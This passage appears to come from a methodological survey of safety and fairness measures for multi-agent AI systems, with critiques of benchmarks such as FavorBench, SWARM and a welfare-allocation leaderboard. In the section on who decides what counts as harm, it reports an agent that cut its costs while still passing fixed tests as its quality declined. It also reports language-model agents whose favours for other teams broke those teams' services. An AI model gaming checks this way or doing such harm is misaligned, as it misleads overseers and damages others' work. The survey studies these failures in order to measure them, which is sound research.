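The penalty halved the harm, but the causal report reduced it almost as much, and requesters completed more tasks with the report. Because the penalty came with information about past harm, the experiment can't show how much of its effect came from the lost points. The results with the reports suggest that information alone accounts for much of the effect. The penalty also sometimes discouraged useful help. In one matched pair of runs, the owner made a safe change without the penalty, but under the penalty it only endorsed the same proposal and didn't change the file.

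The agents only read about this penalty in their instructions and feedback; it doesn't retrain them, as a penalty in constrained learning would. Owners earn nothing from a requester's success, so an owner that cared only about points would never risk a favour under the penalty. The owners still did favours in 70.5% of tasks, so a penalty large enough to deter a reward-maximising agent won't necessarily deter a language model.

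### Charging agents that can't respond

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) studies a simulated market in which agents propose and accept interactions. The main experiments use scripted agents, such as honest, opportunistic and deceptive ones, and only smaller companion studies use language models. The simulator, SWARM, gives each interaction a soft label p, the estimated probability that it is beneficial, instead of labelling it safe or unsafe.

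If an interaction goes wrong with probability 1 − p and then does harm h, its expected harm is (1 − p)h. With p = 0.7 and h = 2, this is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A parameter ρ sets the share of the expected harm that each of the two agents bears, so at ρ = 0.5 each bears 0.3. SWARM's main safety measure, toxicity, is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions.

Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1 and found that toxicity stayed at 0.315 while welfare collapsed. The final column below isn't from their paper. It shows the lowest p at which an agent would profit from an interaction. In the simulation, a good interaction creates a surplus of 2 and a bad one loses 1, and the two agents share the result equally. An agent's payoff is therefore

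½ [2p − (1 − p)] − 2ρ(1 − p),

ignoring taxes, transfers and reputation.

| Share of harm charged to each agent (ρ) | Toxicity | Welfare | Lowest profitable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.315 | −68 | 0.71 |

The scripted agents did not change their behavior as ρ rose, whereas an agent that responded to these payoffs would have refused more of the risky interactions, lowering toxicity. Toxicity and its variation between runs were identical to four decimal places at all six values of ρ tested, and welfare fell by almost exactly 33 for every increase of 0.1. We would expect this if the same interactions took place each time and the simulator only subtracted a larger penalty.

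So the result follows almost entirely from the assumption that agents don't respond to charges, and it is not evidence that charging for harm fails when agents can learn. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents treat charges as accounting entries. In a companion simulation at ρ = 1, they let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt, and toxicity fell by 34% while welfare rose by 137%.

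The negative welfare at ρ = 1 has another cause. Each agent pays the full expected harm, so together they pay twice the harm done, as the two robots in the corridor did under the VCG mechanism. At ρ = 0.5 their combined payments equal the harm. The lowest profitable p is then 0.6, where an interaction's surplus equals its harm to others. Welfare is still positive at that charge, so the collapse at ρ = 1 doesn't show that the agents couldn't pay for the harm they cause.

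In the paper's other main result, toxicity was 0.300 both with strict governance and without governance, but welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance (108.5, compared with 181.4). The strict regime taxed interactions, audited a quarter of them, let reputations decay and temporarily froze agents whose toxicity rose above 0.35. The comparison was not controlled. The ungoverned market had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The governed market added a second opportunist and an agent that deliberately does harm, and had larger gains, losses and harms per interaction. The strict rules may have prevented the added agents from raising toxicity.

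Changing one rule at a time within the strict regime gives better evidence. Raising the tax from 0 to 30% nearly halved welfare and slightly increased toxicity. More frequent audits had little effect on either measure. Tightening the freezing threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 but also reduced welfare by about a quarter. Tightening it further to 0.20 raised toxicity to 0.335 and reduced welfare to 38. Freezing agents therefore gave some protection in this market if the threshold was well chosen.

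Toxicity is an average per interaction, so it can also fail to reflect a reduction in total harm. If a rule halved the number of interactions without changing their quality, toxicity would stay at 0.300 but outsiders would suffer half as much harm. Aiersilan and Savitt report that restrictive governance reduced participation. The restrictions that lowered welfare may therefore also have reduced harm to outsiders in a way that their headline measure doesn't record.

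### Dividing work among twelve recipients

An agent can also decide how much other agents receive. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model in the role of a small-town mayor who assigns tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very different ability. Recipients earn a commission for each task they are assigned, even if they fail it. The mayor receives a table of their scores on standard tests, then regular updates on their performance and on inequality. The benchmark contains 63 sequences of 50 question-answering or mathematics tasks. Failed tasks can go to another recipient, so a sequence may take about 100 rounds.

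Efficiency is the return on investment, the number of correct answers divided by the recipients' computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient gets. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. Changing the units of cost doesn't affect the ranking under this product, though it could under a weighted sum.

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and several simple rules. One rule gives each task to whoever has had the fewest so far, and another gives it to one of the recipients with the highest ROI so far.

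| Allocator | Fairness | ROI | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Highest ROI so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour efficiency over equality. All 20 models divided work less equally than random choice did and got a higher ROI, even though their instructions asked for both fairness and efficiency. But no model's ROI exceeded 70, while the simple efficiency rule reached 122. Grok-4 was less fair and less efficient than the rule that favoured whoever had the fewest tasks. For models like Grok-4, the inequality seems to come at least partly from poor judgement, not only from a preference for efficiency.

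One likely reason is that some models relied too heavily on the initial test scores. The correlation between a recipient's initial profile and the number of tasks it got was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. A recipient with excellent scores may be a large model whose answers cost a lot to produce, so a mayor that relies on those scores can create inequality without much gain in output.

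Limiting the mayor's explanations to one sentence also raised inequality for eight of nine models, but their average ROI barely changed. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered ROI by about 6. A model's allocation in this benchmark therefore depends partly on the prompt and shouldn't be read as evidence of fixed values.

The combined score also doesn't reliably reward balance. Shi and colleagues chose a product so that an allocator couldn't score well by sacrificing one aim for the other, but the efficiency rule had a fairness of only 0.25 and still beat every model because its ROI was so high. Anyone who finds extreme inequality unacceptable would need a separate minimum for fairness.

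The newest of the 20 models dates from September 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of a related question, suggests a different conclusion. It compared language models' judgements about dividing scarce, indivisible resources with people's answers to matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did, but also showed more self-interest.

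These findings don't necessarily conflict, because judging whether a division is fair is different from managing a long series of tasks. A model could rate only equal divisions as fair when asked directly and still keep giving work to the recipient with the best test scores. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same current models to find out whether this happens.

### Who decides what counts as harm

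FavorBench runs the absent teams' tests to determine whether a favour did harm, so the harm score depends on what those tests cover and not on how politely or cautiously the agents describe their work. A change that slowed down another team's service without failing a test would count as harmless. A favour that breaks one test also counts the same as one that breaks several.

Undoing a favour to see whether the harm disappears is a form of leave-one-out blame, so it would miss the harm if two edits each broke the same service. Such overlap is probably rare in FavorBench, where the owner makes the changes and each task starts with a fresh copy of the repository. It could matter more in a system where many agents edit the same files.

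In SWARM, nobody observes harm at all. The simulator combines signals such as task progress, repeated work and the other agent's engagement into a score v̂ between −1 and 1, and converts it into

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂)).

The highest possible p is therefore 0.88, so even a perfect interaction has a toxicity of 0.12. Changing the 2 in the formula would change every toxicity figure, even if the agents did exactly the same things. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge they haven't calibrated p against human labels. Until someone does, p = 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of such interactions turn out well.

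In the language-model experiments, agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity because the scorer rated their cautious language as less cooperative. Soft scores can mislead in this way, but they can also detect gradual changes that a pass-or-fail test misses. In another companion simulation, an agent cut its costs by 98% and kept passing the fixed tests while the soft measures showed its quality declining. An uncalibrated score is still better suited to spotting such trends than to measuring how much harm occurred.

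The Social Welfare Function benchmark also avoids judgement, but does so by counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can penalise a recipient for wording a correct answer differently. The benchmark's fairness measure, the Gini coefficient, is also calculated mechanically. As with parcel robots that belong to one company, it measures how evenly work is divided, in this case by the mayor, and not anyone's welfare.

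Model-based judges can assess harms that are hard to express as a test, but their detection errors can decide the result. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents that act for one party while dealing with another. It measured the effect of a training method in three ways:

| Measure | Harm before training | Harm after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 47.8 | 39.2 | 0.011 |
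| Claude Haiku as judge | 42.6 | 41.4 | 0.75 |
| Fixed check for leaked information | 15.8 | 13.8 | 0.53 |

A researcher would report a significant reduction in harm using the first judge alone, but no clear effect using the second alone. The second judge may miss a real improvement, or the first may respond to changes in wording that barely change the harm. The fixed check can't show which explanation is right because it covers only leaks, while the judges score harm more broadly.

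FavorBench uses GPT-6-Sol as a judge for an easier task. In two passes, the model reads the messages and edits and classifies how the owner responded and whether the requester had asked for help. The absent teams' tests determine whether a favour did harm. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels for the owner's response on 49 of 50 randomly chosen tasks. With a sample that small, its true accuracy could be about 90%, but its mistakes would mostly affect the count of favours and couldn't make a broken service look intact.

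## What the measures have in common and where they disagree

Almost every measure so far, including FavorBench's harm count and the Gini coefficient, starts from the same kind of record, which has a number for each agent or outsider at each step of each episode. The researcher then reduces the record to one figure by adding, averaging or picking out an extreme. For example, team return and the lowest expected return use the same rewards, but the first adds them over the agents and the second takes the minimum. Two measures can therefore rank a pair of teams differently from the same data.

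In the table, the third column lists what the measure does over agents, then over steps, then over episodes.

| Measure | Whose outcome | Agents / steps / episodes | Limit or trade-off | Information needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team return | The team | Sum / sum / mean | Trade-off | Shared reward | Broken rules, division of rewards, outsiders |
| Expected cost | Anyone the cost covers | Sum or separate budgets / sum / mean | Limit on the average | Coded cost and budget | Rare disasters |
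| Violation rate | Anyone the rule covers | Any agent / any step / share | Limit, if capped | A test for the rule, or a detector with known error rates | Severity |
| State-wise constraint | Anyone the rule covers | Worst / worst / every one | Limit | Safety margin at every moment | How long a violation lasts |
| Safe success rate | The team and anyone the rule covers | Whole team / whole episode / share | Either | Tests for success and for the rule | Whether the other episodes were harmful or merely idle |
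| Excess cost in training | Anyone exposed while the team learns | Sum / sum / sum of excesses | Either | Cost of every training episode | Behaviour after training |
| Gini coefficient, Jain's index | Team members | Relative spread / sum / mean, before or after | Trade-off | Each agent's return | Whether everyone is badly off |
| Welfare functions | Team members | Weighted or transformed sum / sum / mean, before or after | Trade-off | Returns in comparable units | Which agent lost |
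| Lowest return | Worst-off member | Minimum / sum / mean, before or after | Either | Each agent's return | Everyone else |
| CVaR | The team | Sum / sum / mean of the worst share | Either | Many episodes | Which agent lost |
| Externality | Listed outsiders | Sum / sum / mean | Either | Each outsider's welfare and a baseline | Anyone not listed |

Policy B, the parcel team that cuts through the pedestrian lane, has the same return as policy A but scores worse on the other measures. After retraining with a lane penalty, it could score better than A on team return (31 against 30) and violation rate (0 against 1 in 100), while one robot still earned nothing and the shopkeeper still lost 8. A paper that reported only return and violations would present the new policy as more productive and safer.

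The fourth column matters most when measures conflict. A team that exceeds a limit is ruled out however well it does elsewhere, but in a trade-off, enough extra return can make up for any amount of harm.

### Comparing methods on reward and violations

A researcher with several methods and two measures can start by discarding any method that another beats on both. The methods that remain are called Pareto-efficient. Choosing among them requires a view about how much reward a violation is worth, and Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, try many such views at once. They compare single-agent methods on industrial planning problems, rescale reward and violation to lie between 0 and 1, and compute

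S = αR − (1 − α)C,

where R is the rescaled reward, C the rescaled violation and α the weight on reward. They do this for 101 values of α from 0 to 1, and call a method the best performer if it has the highest score over the largest part of that range.

Suppose method X has a reward of 0.9 and a violation of 0.5, and method Y has 0.6 and 0.1. X's reward is 0.3 higher and its violation is 0.4 higher, so X scores higher only if 0.3α > 0.4(1 − α), which means α is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Y scores higher across about 57% of the range of α. Nothing suggests that users' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this doesn't mean that 57% of users should prefer Y. Publishing the crossing point is more useful, because readers can compare it with their own weight.

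Varying the weight can also miss a good option. A third method, Z, with a reward of 0.7 and a violation of 0.35, would not have the highest score at any weight, even though neither X nor Y beats it on both measures. An operator who can tolerate a violation of up to 0.4 should still choose Z, because X exceeds the limit and Y earns less. Similarly, no penalty singled out the best policy within budget in Go or Wait.

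Ramanujam and colleagues warn that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high reward. It can also inflate small differences. The next table applies their procedure to the *SafeDiSTL* results for robots pushing a package past three obstacles, setting the lowest value of each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. The last two columns are not in either paper.

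| Method | Return | Episodes with a violation | Share of weights at which it wins | The same, without MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 106.5 | 97.4% | 5% | 28% |
| SafeDiSTL | 104.1 | 82.6% | 26% | 49% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 98.8 | 78.8% | 69% | 23% |
| MACPO | 48.7 | 92.5% | 0% | not included |

MACPO is worse than both SafeDiSTL and MAPPO-Lagrangian on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. But its very low return stretches the reward scale, which makes the other three methods look almost equal on reward. Leaving it out changes the winner from MAPPO-Lagrangian to SafeDiSTL. The protocol by Gorsane and colleagues rescales returns in the same way, so its averages across tasks also depend on which methods a researcher includes. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. Researchers can report violations as a multiple of the budget, and they can report return as a share of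 the best achievable return when that is known, as Ramanujam and colleagues do for problems that conventional optimisation software can solve.

The ranking is also fragile because results vary widely between training runs. SafeDiSTL's violation rate has a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points across six runs, and it is only 3.8 points higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Another six runs could easily put SafeDiSTL ahead on both measures, in which case MAPPO-Lagrangian would no longer be best on either.

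A weighted score always produces a winner, even here, where all four methods break the rule in more than three quarters of episodes and an operator with a limit of 1% would reject them all. Ramanujam and colleagues separately count how often each method meets a cost budget of 25. Their most successful method was Pareto-efficient in seven environments but met the budget in only five, so in at least two it was Pareto-efficient while exceeding the budget.

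It is therefore better to apply safety limits first and compare rewards afterwards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares eight single-agent methods this way on 24 robot tasks. The winner of each task is the method that earns the most reward among those that stay within the limit. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations continue, won eight tasks but stayed within the limit on only 71% of the 24. A single-agent version of MAPPO-Lagrangian won two and stayed within the limit on 96%. P3O looks like the better choice for someone who can test each trained policy and discard the unsafe ones, and the Lagrangian method for someone who can't.

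The comparison holds only for the budget tested. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the budget for the Lagrangian method from 25 to 15, it lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the budget from 25 to 35. A paper that reports results at two or three budgets gives readers some idea of how much a stricter budget would reduce reward.

### How much a clean test proves

If a team breaks a rule in a share p of episodes, and episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

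p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Episodes, all without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Def-MARL's two main drone tests each used 16 flights. A sample of 32 is common for measuring return, including in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), which sets standard baselines for teams that learn from recorded data. The next three rows give the test sizes in *SafeDiSTL*.

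The formula assumes that the episodes are independent draws from the conditions the team will face. If a researcher runs 500 episodes on five street layouts, and the team is dangerous only on some kinds of street, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 500.

More episodes also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate with one obstacle averages 35.6% across six trained teams. If all six had that rate, chance alone would give their scores over 500 episodes a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 9.6 points, so most of the variation comes from differences between the teams. Treating the six as a sample of what training can produce gives a 95% interval for the average of roughly 26% to 46%, and running a million episodes with each team would hardly narrow it.

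Training runs need a separate calculation, using the same formula as the clean test but with n as the number of runs. If all six runs produce a safe team, up to 39% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. With ten safe runs, this limit falls to 26%. It matters more to an operator who plans to retrain for every new city than to one who will deploy one of the tested teams.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra runs reduce the uncertainty in a final score. Averaged over eight tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to produce similar scores.

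Following standard statistical advice for returns can also hide safety failures. Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising runs with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results so that a few outliers don't dominate. Suppose eight of ten runs never break a rule and the other two break it in half of all episodes. The interquartile mean of the violation rates is 0, while the ordinary mean is 10%. The outliers matter most for safety, so a paper should report the violation rate of every run.

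Their protocol also runs the final, larger test on the best joint policy found during training. If "best" means highest return, a constrained method can be judged on a policy it discarded later in training. In Go or Wait, where the team alternates between going and waiting, selecting by return would always pick the version that breaks the budget.

### When failed agents drop out of the average

An average across agents can improve because some of them fail. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) train simulated cars to cooperate, using control barrier functions to keep each car safe. A car leaves the simulation when it arrives, crashes or drives off the road. If many cars crash early, their short trips lower the average time, and the emptier road can shorten the remaining cars' trips.

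The researchers therefore divide the average time and energy by the success rate, the share of cars that arrive. Multiplying their published times by the success rate recovers the approximate averages before this correction:

| Setting | Method | Cars that arrived | Average time, in steps | Time divided by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tollgate | IPPO | 8% | 225 | 2,809 |
| Tollgate | HMARL-CBF | 99% | 366 | 369 |
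| Roundabout | Curriculum learning | 82% | 273 | 333 |
| Roundabout | HMARL-CBF | 99% | 399 | 403 |

At the tollgate, IPPO looks much faster than HMARL-CBF until the correction reverses the order. At the roundabout, the correction is too weak to reverse it. Curriculum learning, which adds cars gradually during training, still has a better corrected time than HMARL-CBF even though 18% of its cars fail. It is also faster than two of the other three versions of HMARL-CBF, although Ahmad and colleagues write that their method is more time-efficient in every environment.

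Dividing average time by the success rate lets a method halve its arrivals without worsening its score, as long as it also halves its average time. The score is also undefined when no car arrives, as happened with one method at the tollgate. It would be safer to set a minimum arrival rate first, then report the times of the cars that arrived, along with an average that counts every failed trip at the full time limit.

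The same bias affects costs. In many simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that falls at step 10 cannot break a speed limit afterwards. In one of their walking tasks, Tomilin and colleagues add a cost for falling, which makes an early fall a less effective way to stay within budget.

### A reporting plan for a new coordination protocol

Suppose a company has designed a protocol in which parcel robots reserve a stretch of street by radio before entering it. The company wants to know whether robots using this protocol perform better than teams trained with MAPPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian. Gorsane and colleagues' standard covers much of the statistics, and the other steps cover what it leaves out.

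1. Before training, the researchers write down the limits. For example, a robot may enter the pedestrian lane in at most 1% of episodes, and each robot must average at least 5 parcels. They then check that MAPPO, trained on reward alone, breaks these limits. On two of the easiest tasks in *CRAX*, even the unconstrained method stayed within budget, so those tasks could only compare rewards.

2. They list the outsiders, such as pedestrians, the shopkeeper and drivers stuck behind a robot, and ask people who use the street whom they have forgotten. They state the baseline, ideally both an idle team and the vans that the robots replace. They also keep the final count of harm separate from the training signal, much as Choudhury and colleagues use tests that the agents can't see.

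3. Every method gets the same information. The protocol comes with a radio channel, so the comparison needs a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian that can send messages but has no reservation rule. Otherwise the radio might deserve the credit. Gorsane and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the papers they reviewed from 2021 had no experiment of this kind, in which researchers remove one component at a time.

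4. Every method gets the same tuning effort. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), which generates tasks that require teamwork, ran 75 trials for each of five algorithms on each of three sets of layouts, with four training runs per trial. The company's trials should include the protocol's own settings, such as how long a reservation lasts. Tuning can decide the result: in *CRAX*, lowering one general training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 roughly tripled the reward of three methods on a task and put them ahead of the previous leader.

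5. The rule for choosing settings has to include the limits. *Certifying cooperation* selects settings by how often agents reach the exit, and Cardei and colleagues select them by return. Either rule could pick a reckless version of each method here. The company should instead take the highest return among settings that meet every limit.

6. Each method trains ten times, the number Gorsane and colleagues recommend. The researchers record how far cost exceeds its budget throughout training, without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. In *CRAX*, three of four constrained methods went over budget while learning to control a humanoid's speed, although all four finished within it.

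7. Each trained team then runs 3,000 episodes on streets that played no part in training or tuning. If episodes last 1,000 steps, this takes 3 million steps per team, compared with the 20 million that Gorsane and colleagues suggest for training methods like MAPPO. A team can show with 95% confidence that it meets the 1% limit if it has at most 20 violations. Thirty violations would put its measured rate exactly at the limit, which leaves about an even chance that the true rate is higher.

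8. The robots also work with unfamiliar partners. Combining two robots from one training run with one from another gives 90 mixed teams per method. Further tests add a rival firm's robot that ignores reservations, and radio messages that arrive late or not at all. Gorsane and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover groups whose members have different interests, and they point to other work for that, including Melting Pot, a benchmark that places trained agents among strangers.

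9. The company publishes each robot's return in each episode, the violations in each run, every listed outsider's gain or loss, and all failed deliveries. Readers can then calculate the lowest return, a Gini coefficient or the average of the worst 5% of episodes for themselves.

Familiar and unfamiliar teams need separate results, because a protocol that works only when everyone follows it may be fine in a private warehouse but dangerous on a public street. For each type of team, the researchers first remove the methods that break a limit, then those that another method beats on every remaining measure.

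This may leave no single winner. Suppose the protocol and MAPPO-Lagrangian both meet the limits, but the protocol delivers 28 parcels with a loss of 1 to the shopkeeper, while MAPPO-Lagrangian delivers 30 with a loss of 4. The protocol is the better choice if her loss counts more than two thirds as much as the company's reward. The company should publish that threshold, since once it knows the results it has an interest in choosing a weight above or below it.
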